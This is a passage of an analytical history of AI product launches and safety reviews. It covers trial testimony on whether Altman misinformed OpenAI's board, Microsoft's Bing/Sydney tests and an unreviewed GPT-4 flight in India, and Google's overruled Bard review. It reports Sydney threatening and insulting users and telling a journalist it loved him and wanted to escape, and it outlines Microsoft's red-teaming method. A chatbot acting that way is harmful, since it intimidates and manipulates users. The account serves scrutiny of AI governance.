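Zilis's testimony is the easiest of the three to challenge. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was at first a plaintiff in the case, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. When she recalled messages that she had not remembered at her deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had come back. But Zilis had sent Altman a warm message when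 she heard that the board had fired him, so she does not look like an old enemy. In court she also called ChatGPT's release "that whole massive thing." Nobody would have called it that on the day of the release, November 30, 2022, so the board's extreme concern must have come at least a few days later.

She can't have meant "entire board" literally, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and all three had known about the launch. When witnesses say the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, they mean the directors who didn't work at OpenAI. The evidence for that narrower claim is good. Toner and McCauley have an interest in justifying Altman's firing, and Zilis has ties to Musk, but these are different motives, and the fact is simple enough to remember well.

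OpenAI has not really disputed this account. When Toner gave hers in 2024, the company said it was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to an independent review that had found the board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development (Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). That finding is compatible with what the directors say. Toner testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" to do with honesty and resistance to oversight, and a director can object to what a chief executive says about a launch without thinking the product is dangerous.

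Altman's answers in court were just as general. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked Altman whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying. Altman said he had not heard her testimony, according to Futurism.

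### Whether a demo needed the board's attention

A better defense of Altman than his own is that hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to matter much. Boards don't need to hear about every demo, and directors who got a message about each one would soon stop reading them. On this view, Altman didn't tell the board because he, like nearly everyone else at the company, wrongly thought the launch was too small to mention, not because he was hiding it.

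The evidence supports much of this. The low forecasts are among the best-supported facts about the launch, and the number of staff who had not heard of it suggests carelessness more than concealment. But according to Lightcap, the executives spent a whole meeting on the decision, so they didn't treat it as routine. Although few users were expected, the release was a new departure for the company because it made a general chatbot available to the public.

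Toner testified that OpenAI showed GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, more than six months before its release. That supports the defense, since management evidently did bring the board the model it thought important. But that winter Altman was also telling the directors about the safety approval of individual GPT-4 features. This makes the silence about ChatGPT look worse, because if single features were worth the board's time, a new public product could have been on the agenda too.

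The features may have come up only because the Deployment Safety Board had to approve them, whereas it probably had no duty to review ChatGPT. If so, no rule required ChatGPT to go to either of the two bodies outside the executive team that might have reviewed it.

The defense also confuses telling the board with asking its permission. An email on November 29 would have taken Altman a minute and committed him to nothing. It probably wouldn't have changed the launch, since the words "research preview" would have given directors no more reason to worry than the staff had. But it would have given people outside the project a chance to ask about misuse, a question no participant remembers anyone pressing on the last night. Within days, ChatGPT's success meant that low expectations were no longer an excuse, so what Altman told the directors in that first week matters more for judging his candor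 than his silence before the launch.

On its own, the omission looks forgivable, and Toner didn't present it as a sufficient reason for the firing. The defense doesn't apply to the other two episodes, in which the complaint is that Altman gave wrong information about a formal review.

### Three additions to GPT-4

Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* drew on insiders' accounts to tell the first of these stories in a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, reports that in "winter 2022" Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety body with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the body had approved only one. The winter must be the one that began in December 2022, because the directors first saw GPT-4 in summer 2022. The meeting therefore took place within weeks of ChatGPT's launch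 and before GPT-4's public release.

This is a more serious charge than the one about ChatGPT, because a poor forecast can't explain it. A director who hears that the safety board has approved a feature has no reason to ask more about it. If Hagey's version is right, the review was working, since it had not approved two of the three features, and the failure was in what the directors were told. They would have been in the same position as the top NASA officials before the Challenger launch.

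The sworn testimony is less detailed than Hagey's account. A lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's claim of approval for all three enhancements was among the incidents behind the firing, and she replied, "Yes, that was a factor." The number three and the description of what Altman had said both came from the lawyer's question. McCauley confirmed that the claim contributed to the firing, but she didn't state how many features had approval. The figure of one comes from Hagey's reporting of what Toner learned. On the 2024 podcast, Toner made a broader and vaguer statement, that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

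Sutskever's deposition allows a small check on Hagey's reporting, because Eddy read him two sentences about himself from an article she had published in the *Journal* in March 2025. He confirmed the first, which said that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to shift so that Altman could be replaced. He disputed the second, which said that he had expected employees to cheer when Altman went, and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He also said that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article. She was right about his plan but off about how he expected employees to react, as one would expect of a careful reporter relying on other people's accounts. Whether Altman claimed approval for three features is closer to the kind of fact she got right. But her insiders may well have included the directors or people they talked to, so her agreement with McCauley doesn't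 count as independent confirmation.

Altman may also have made an honest mistake. He could have taken a conditional yes for a final one, or said "approved" about features he believed were about to pass. The safety board's process in 2022 was loose enough to allow this. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies they were fairly slapdash at first. She also compared building AI models to alchemy, meaning that nobody has a clear-cut test for whether they are safe. But even an honest mistake would have left the directors with a false belief about the only formal check on GPT-4 and no routine way to discover the error.

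Written records could settle the dispute. If staff were already keeping the case files that Microsoft later described, each feature should have one, and the dates would show which of the three had approval on the day of the meeting.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' opinion

The main source for the other story is the deposition of Murati, who took part in the events. The jury saw it on May 6, and *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest report of this part of it. Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. She found "misalignment" between the two men and said that what they were saying was "not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure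 that the model went through the board. She answered "No" when the lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

Peters doesn't name the model. McCauley's and Sutskever's depositions identify it as GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

According to Murati's testimony, OpenAI did review GPT-4 Turbo. People who say the company skipped the review leave out the second half of her account, and Musk's lawyer, Molo, helped spread this version. On May 7, the day after the jury watched Murati's testimony, Molo examined David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo contended Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not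 accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

Lawyers may put hypothetical facts to an expert, and Schizer's task was only to say what the facts would mean if Molo proved them. He had no knowledge of the events. He charged $1,500 an hour, estimated his pay so far at between $300,000 and $375,000, and had never testified as an expert before, although none of that makes his answer wrong. The problem is that the question assumed both a false statement and a release without review, and Murati's testimony supports the first but contradicts the second.

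Some of Schizer's answer would still hold if the question were corrected, since he also said that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable. But the corrected question would describe a different kind of event, because the original described a model that reached the public unexamined, while Murati said only that this might have happened if she had taken Altman's word.

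It is harder to say whether Altman was trying to get around the review. The safety board's rule applied to a model's first release, and a lawyer could reasonably have wondered whether an improved version of a reviewed model counted as new. Kwon may have said something tentative that Altman heard, or chose to hear, as a no. "Misalignment" is a mild word for what Murati found. But she had spoken to both men, and she did not soften her answer when the lawyer questioning her asked directly.

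Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related," and the Khaleej Times reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. She now runs a rival AI company, but rivalry can't explain her statement that the review took place, because that statement helps OpenAI. It also presents her favorably, as the person who insisted on the review.

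Two other witnesses gave Murati's account little independent support. McCauley agreed that Altman's misstatement about the lawyers had been a factor in the firing. Sutskever had covered the misstatement in a section of the 52-page memo he sent to the outside directors, under a heading about "lying to Mira." But Eddy's questioning of Sutskever showed that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of the latter point. At the time, he had believed he knew because of what he had heard secondhand.

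McCauley said that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect." Her knowledge of the episode seems to have come from Murati through Sutskever, so Murati appears to be the only firsthand witness, with some messages to support her account. The screenshots are stronger evidence than Sutskever's and McCauley's agreement because they show messages written before the firing and the lawsuit. The directors may also have counted the episode against Altman without knowing how it had ended, since the author of the memo didn't know.

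The joint safety board's procedure was a formal review by the standards of 2023, but in this case whether a model had to undergo it at all depended on what one executive told another about a third's opinion. There is no written exemption in Murati's account, although one would expect a document if the legal department had really granted an exemption. Murati discovered the problem in a single conversation with Kwon, which took place because she did not trust what she had heard.

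### What the oath and the lawyers add

Sworn testimony has an advantage over the interviews about ChatGPT's launch, because a hostile lawyer asks questions that a friendly host leaves out. Within a few minutes, Eddy got Sutskever to admit that an accusation in his memo to the board, which he wrote to get the chief executive fired, was hearsay he had never checked. He had believed Murati. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to any of the people he named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

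Sworn questioning works less well on character than on events. Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, then whether he always told the truth. Altman said that he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first replied that he believed he was honest, and when pressed said, "I do not think so," according to DW. Answers like these would have been much harder to give to a question about one meeting in the winter of 2022, with the safety board's file at hand.

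Musk's lawyers wanted examples of deceit, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that the accusers had relied on gossip. Neither side had much to gain from finding out how many tests ChatGPT had passed or who gave the final order to launch it. The suit was about a charity, and Sutskever's own lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about the events behind the firing were a waste of time, calling them "granular details of examples." A history of launch decisions consists largely of such details, even if a court has little use for them.

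The lawyers shaped the answers too. Almost all of McCauley's six points are a lawyer's sentences to which she answered yes. The jury saw segments of her deposition, and the public has only parts of several others. Eddy said on the record that many of the exhibits Musk's lawyers had shown Sutskever had highlighting that was not in the originals, and Molo agreed that the originals did not have it. Highlighting draws a witness's attention to particular passages, though it does not falsify anything.

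Sworn testimony still depends on what witnesses remember. In October 2025, Sutskever was answering questions about events from two and three years earlier, and he did not remember many things, including the month he left OpenAI. Some witnesses also had money or a job at stake. Sutskever still held a financial interest in the company and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, "because I don't know who else it would be." Musk owned a competitor. Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him.

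Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the court the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe." Two weeks into the testimony, its writer had seen no smoking-gun document. The judge kept some weaker material out, stopping Molo when he tried to bring up a *New Yorker* profile by Ronan Farrow that dwelt on Altman's untrustworthiness, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief that the cross-examination was still "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations." That description is too sweeping for the allegations about GPT-4 Turbo, because a participant testified to what she had heard and done. It is more accurate for those about the three GPT-4 features, at least until someone produces the approvals.

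## Bing Chat in the public record

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from public sources: a complaint on a support forum, screenshots of conversations, executives' posts and the company's own statements. The most telling is the forum complaint, which predates the launch.

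### A complaint from India

By February 2023, Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney for about two years. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, quotes the spokesperson Caitlin Roulston, who said the tests began in India in late 2020 on "earlier models" and helped inform the new Bing. According to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*, the company had previously built separate bots for different websites and services, and with Sydney it moved toward a single one.

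A user named Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Gupta wrote that the chatbot had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed." It also said that a threat to share screenshots was futile and called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid." *Items tagged bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply that included the sentence "I am beyond your feedback." A second user wrote that Microsoft should either fix the bot or remove it. Semafor reported that the Microsoft representative who answered did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

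*Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine because Gupta had pasted them into the post. The post's date is good evidence that they were, since few people outside the tests had heard of Sydney in November 2022. A forger would have had to guess both the code name and the hostile manner that users elsewhere encountered three months later.

### Two weeks in February 2023

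The new Bing summarized search results, answered follow-up questions and wrote poems or letters on request. Microsoft gave access to people from a waiting list. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, pointed out on February 15 that Microsoft's launch demonstration had been full of errors. By then the first users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot argued with or threatened them, and he took his title from one of its replies, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." The *New York Times* put a stranger conversation on its front page, in which the chatbot told the paper's columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married.

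Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search, wrote on February 21 that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend." This fits what Microsoft later published about how Bing worked. For each reply, the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, some search results and a set of hidden instructions. As a conversation grew, its text, including the chatbot's own odd replies, made up more of this input, and the instructions probably had less influence.

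Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per session and fifty per day (a turn is one message and one reply), and soon raised both limits slightly. Ribas mentioned the cap in his post, so it was in force within two weeks of the launch. Bing also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

Bing is a better argument for early release than ChatGPT was. Microsoft had a waiting list, so the fault reached a limited number of people, and the company responded within days. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made this case to Roose, saying such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab."

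Scott may have been right about the lab, but Microsoft had also been testing Sydney outside it. On February 20, Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention on Mastodon to Gupta's thread and added that Microsoft seemed to have tried Sydney in Indonesia too. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and a frequent critic of the industry, wrote that he had first taken the thread for a hoax. An ordinary user had found much the same behavior eleven weeks before the launch, in the way Scott recommended, but nobody who could act on the results seems to have read them.

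Several outlets drew a stronger conclusion. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* argued that Microsoft was aware of the bot's flaws because it had tested the bot in India and Indonesia. The thread shows only that one employee read the complaint and did not recognize the product. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases in its analysis. Parakhin had reason to prefer looking ignorant to looking reckless, but his first claim was so easy to disprove that he probably believed it.

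Not knowing about one post is a weaker excuse for failing to foresee the problem. Semafor's reporter was willing to excuse executives for overlooking a few forum messages, but not for forgetting that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter bot Tay after less than a day. In the month Bing launched, Scott said that Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems.

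Microsoft also waited until the middle of March to tell users which model they had been talking to. According to GeekWire, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of the model. The preview had begun five weeks earlier, so OpenAI's most capable model first reached the public through a search engine, more than a month before OpenAI announced it.

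### The other test in India

Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the Deployment Safety Board, its joint review body with OpenAI, had approved the test. People often confuse this test with the Sydney tests, which may have overlapped with it but raise different questions.

| | Sydney tests | GPT-4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Late 2020 | Some time in 2022 |
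| Place | India, and reportedly Indonesia | India |
| Model | "Earlier models" that Microsoft did not name | An early version of GPT-4, which supplied some of the results |
| Safety board | Tests began before the board's procedures existed | No review beforehand, approval afterward |
| Microsoft's confirmation | February 2023 | June 2024, after a denial |

The second test became public through Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division who resigned in April 2024 and that June helped organize an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies asking for whistleblower protections. He told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of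 the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

Kokotajlo's accusation was secondhand, and Microsoft denied it. Frank Shaw, a spokesman, said the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said technology based on GPT-4 had first been released in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. While the denial stood, the accusation looked weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and called the charges thin.

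After the article appeared, Microsoft withdrew the denial. Shaw said that "after more research," the company had discovered "a small flight" (an experiment that gives some users a new version of a product) in which an early form of GPT-4 supplied some of Bing's answers. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand and said that approval had come later. The NZ Herald's reprint still carries the denial without the correction, so its readers will conclude that Kokotajlo was wrong.

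It is unclear why Microsoft first got it wrong. Shaw may have asked people who did not know about the flight, which is plausible for a small experiment a year and a half earlier. That would mean the company had no record its own spokesman could easily find. Or somebody may have known and hoped the matter would go away. Because Microsoft's firm statement about which model had run in India was false, Roulston's February 2023 statement for the company on nearly the same subject, that the Sydney tests used earlier models, also deserves some caution.

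It is unclear which model insulted Deepa Gupta. Microsoft dated its first work on GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022, and Kokotajlo placed the India test in that year, so the test probably took place between September and December. Gupta posted on November 23, within that period. Willison thought the replies showed all the misbehavior that users of the GPT-4 version later reported, and Kokotajlo spoke of strange behavior toward users. This evidence is consistent with Gupta having talked to GPT-4 and with the post being one of the reports that reached the board, but nobody has shown either, and an older model can be rude too. If both are true, somebody at OpenAI or Microsoft had heard about the behavior before the launch, but the reports had not reached Parakhin.

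Shaw's mention of a predecessor to the safety board is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's October 2023 statement that the joint board's procedures dated to 2021. The procedures may be older than the board's name. The discrepancy matters little for the India test, since Shaw conceded that no review came first. Microsoft described the board's written remit as covering a model's "first release or downstream deployment," and a test in a partner's search engine seems to be a downstream deployment. However, Microsoft wrote that description a year after the test, and the engineers who started the test may have considered it an experiment that needed no approval.

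An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, reports that an employee stopped the director Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored." According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in one report about the breach.

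Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds, from the same investigation, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If so, people at OpenAI knew about the test in advance, and Microsoft ignored a warning as well as a rule. But the article is unreliable on details. It says Microsoft confirmed the test only after the *New Yorker* story, when Microsoft had done so almost two years earlier. It may also have confused this advice with OpenAI's later warning about the Bing launch.

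Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the India test before the jury in Musk's lawsuit on May 7, 2026. NeuronFeed reports that she described how Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Piedmont Exedra's report on the same day in court omits the incident, though Microsoft had already conceded it. Campbell thought the model itself posed little risk but worried about the precedent.

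Both parts of that judgment seem right. A small test of an early GPT-4 in a search engine could produce insults and false answers, but was unlikely to cause a disaster. But running it before the review made the review a formality. Once a test has run, the board can no longer protect the people who took part, and refusing approval would mean admitting that its own members' companies had broken the rule. If the same engineers had a more dangerous model two years later, they would remember that approval could wait. Kokotajlo's complaint that the board did nothing and Microsoft's statement that the board approved the test may well describe the same event.

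### Warnings and rivals

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slower with the launch of Bing Chat. According to Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, OpenAI had warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) quotes the *Journal* as writing that reducing them "might take time".

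That is a warning about timing, which is milder than some headlines suggested. These summaries don't indicate that OpenAI asked Microsoft not to launch, and they leave out who gave the warning, when, and whether it was in writing. The warning is even harder to reconcile with Shaw's statement that a joint review had approved the release. OpenAI's representatives may have voted for a launch that their colleagues thought premature, or the warning may have come first and Microsoft may have then done enough to satisfy the reviewers. The minutes of the review would show which of these happened.

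OpenAI had a commercial interest in Microsoft moving more slowly, because both companies sold the same technology and OpenAI had its own chatbot. But OpenAI was following its own advice at the time by holding GPT-4 back until March. The warning was also accurate, and within about a week users were getting the kind of reply it described.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) repeats the *Journal*'s finding that OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before opening ChatGPT to the public, just as Microsoft was beginning to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, while others argued that Bing could learn from how the public used it. OpenAI's insiders date the launch decision to about two weeks before the release, so "a few weeks" is a little long, though the companies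 may have talked about a chatbot before OpenAI settled on a date. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about ChatGPT in advance, but OpenAI's outside directors did not.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Google had long been Microsoft's biggest rival in AI. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports that he had opposed Diane Greene as a candidate for OpenAI's board because she had been a Google executive. Lawyers also showed him an older email in which he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became Microsoft, a reference to how Microsoft had started as IBM's partner and then overtaken it. The email is better evidence of motive than his testimony because he wrote it to colleagues with no jury in mind, and it shows that he was worried about OpenAI as well as Google.

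The launch did little to Google's business at first. Testifying in the US government's antitrust case against Google in October 2023, Nadella denied that AI had shifted Bing's market share dramatically and said that even the app downloads were not "something you write home about," as Fortune (2023) reported. He had a reason to play down the effect, because Google was arguing that chatbots had made the search market more competitive, and Microsoft gained if the judge disagreed. These statements make it believable that a company that had seen ChatGPT take off, and that thought of search as Google's market, would be reluctant to wait for a more polite model, though none of them explains why Microsoft chose February 7.

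### Microsoft's account of its own review

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), updated in April of that year, describes far more preparation for release than anyone at OpenAI has described for ChatGPT. Exploratory analysis of GPT-4 began in the late summer of 2022, soon after a demonstration by OpenAI had persuaded Ribas's team to build the model into search. Microsoft and OpenAI first attacked the model with no safeguards added, to find out what harm it could do. A team of experts then carried out "numerous rounds" of attacks on Bing before the preview opened. Other testers used the product normally and looked for faults.

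The paper also explains how Microsoft measured harm on a large scale. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. A chatbot acting as the user held those conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labeled the results by following guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists. Staff revised the guidelines until the model's labels agreed well with people's. They used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content, and repeated the measurement whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

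Microsoft's testing method was serious, but it was poorly suited to catching the failures Bing had. Simulated conversations can only reveal problems that the template writers anticipated, and the measures Microsoft lists cover jailbreaks, harmful content and claims unsupported by search results. Sullen replies and declarations of love to a journalist don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Microsoft wrote that it learned "during the preview period" that very long sessions drift away from the intended tone, so its testers either had not held very long conversations or had seen nothing alarming in them. The paper gives no figures for the number, length or results of the tests.

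Microsoft called the waiting list itself a safeguard, because limiting the number of users let it find misuse before a broader release. It said it was changing Bing daily in response to what it learned. It also required a Microsoft account and kept child accounts out. These measures fit a preview meant as a trial, and Microsoft did act as though it were running one in the first weeks.

On paper, Bing's public launch came closer to having a formal review than ChatGPT's did. Microsoft had worked with the model for about five months and had its Responsible AI Standard, and its Office of Responsible AI and its ethics committee, Aether, took part. If Shaw's account is right, a joint body with OpenAI also gave approval. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the time that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the risks together. The informal launch decision was the earlier one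 in India, where Microsoft gave people outside the company access to a more capable model and obtained permission afterward.

### Who decided, and who knew

Nobody has publicly named the person who gave final approval for the February 7 release. Microsoft's paper uses "we" throughout. Nadella ran the company, Parakhin ran the division, Ribas led the team that built the product, and Mehdi and Scott spoke for it afterward. Any of them could probably have delayed the release. The public record also doesn't show who authorized the flight in India, when it was later approved, or who approved it.

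The outside evidence shows what people at Microsoft could have known, but not whether the people who chose the launch date knew it. A complaint describing the chatbot's hostile manner had been on Microsoft's own public forum since November, and OpenAI had warned about bizarre replies. Parakhin's mistaken tweet suggests that the forum complaint never reached him. OpenAI's warning is much more likely to have reached senior managers, because partners with billions of dollars at stake usually send such warnings to people at that level.

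The seriousness of the failure depends on whether the managers had heard of the behavior. If they had not, Microsoft's mistake was to run a test for two years without reading what its users wrote, and better handling of complaints would have fixed it. If they had, they accepted a known fault to launch sooner. That could still have been defensible for a limited preview, as long as they had decided in advance how much bad behavior would make them stop.

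If the Bing team followed Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, there should be an approved impact assessment and a set of test results, both with names and dates, and these would settle this. The April 2023 paper includes neither.

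## Bard and Gemini image generation in leaked documents and official apologies

Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on March 21, 2023, six weeks after Microsoft launched the new Bing. Google added an image generator in February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini within days. Some reports treat the two launches as one. Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, published after the images had caused a scandal, describes how managers overrode a safety review of "Gemini," but that review took place in 2023, before the chatbot had an image generator.

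The evidence for the two cases also differs greatly. Employees leaked a good deal about Bard, and Google has defended the decision to release it. Google apologized for Gemini's image generator the day after switching off pictures of people, but much less has leaked about how the company came to release that feature.

### "Code red"

Long before Google offered the public a chatbot, it announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 *New York Times* article reprinted by Communications Today. Later that month, Love and Alba (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that Google's engineers could have trouble getting access to its most advanced models and often brainstormed with other companies' models instead. The reporters had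 interviewed 18 current and former workers and seen internal documents.

ChatGPT's success changed Google's attitude to risk. In December 2022 its senior leaders declared a "code red" over the competition. According to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, the leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults as long as Google called it an "experiment."

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives of the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. He said Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for releases. The *Times* learned of this from a recording in which Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group and had attended the meeting, described it to her staff. In her retelling, Walker called AI "the company priority," asked for concerns, and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives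 answered that they would maintain safety standards.

The recording is better evidence than the recollections of ChatGPT's launch, because Gennai was speaking at most about four months after the events, to colleagues who had to act on what she told them. But she was paraphrasing someone else, and some of the bluntness may be hers.

Bloomberg described a December meeting of Gennai's group, possibly the same one, at which she discussed the scores Google gave its products before release. In some categories, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100 percent. For "fairness," Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai thought that 99 percent might not be necessary and that a product could launch at "80, 85 percent, or something." Love and Alba don't explain what the percentages measured, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a product scoring 85 would be than one scoring 99. A company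 may reasonably accept a lower score for a trial product, but one would expect it to ask first what the missing points meant for users. The only reason Bloomberg's account gives for accepting a lower score is that Google might not have time to wait for perfection.

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email seen by the *Times* that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that a few weeks can make the difference.

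Google's later history counts against this theory. Bard appeared almost four months after ChatGPT, yet by May 2026 Google reported 900 million regular users of Gemini, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own over Gemini in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Google could probably have spent a few more weeks on Bard without lasting harm. Its leaders couldn't have known that in December 2022, and their defenders can reply that Google caught up because it hurried.

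### Two reviewers against Bard

Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told *Wired* that Google gave her 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarizes the *Wired* article. Bard's release on March 21 came 100 days after December 11, so Google roughly kept to its schedule if the count began with the code red.

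About 80,000 people helped test Bard. One former employee recalled that when early prototypes were asked for the biography of a person with an Indian name, they would describe a Bollywood actor. Another asked for a rap about throwing car batteries into the ocean and got verses about tying people to the batteries so they would drown.

Google also asked its staff to try Bard shortly before the launch, and Bloomberg saw screenshots of their discussion. One employee called the chatbot "a pathological liar." Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, someone had posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

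These messages date from before the launch, and similar records are missing for ChatGPT. They are a selection of Bard's worst answers and don't show how often it gave such answers. Love and Alba mention in one sentence that some people at Google thought the checks were sufficient and Bard safer than its competitors, but they quote none of them.

The formal objection came from Gennai's group, which ran Google's AI Principles review. The group usually took months to examine a system, according to *Wired*'s sources, but Google pressed it to go faster. The reviewers worked evenings and weekends and still could not keep up with the new models and features. In March two of them recommended in their risk evaluation that Google block the release, because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai then removed the recommendation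 and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

In response to the reports, Gennai wrote to the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms." She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a limited experimental launch appropriate with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

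Gennai doesn't deny that she changed the document or removed the recommendation. In her reply to the *Times*, she in effect argues that the recommendation should never have been there. The two sides disagree about how she treated the severity of the risks, but both may be right, since she could have listed more risks while lowering the severity rating of each. Comparing the reviewers' version with Gennai's would settle this, but neither has been made public.

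Two years later, Google told *Wired* that no team with "a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching. This apparent denial is compatible with everything the reviewers' side has alleged. If reviewers had no say over experiments, their recommendation doesn't count under Google's wording. And if Gennai deleted it, the group as a whole never made one.

### Whether a preview needed the usual steps

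Gennai's main defense is that Bard was a preview. According to Fox Business, she said the usual review steps did not apply to demos. Fox's source, an anonymous former high-level employee, rejected this with an obscenity.

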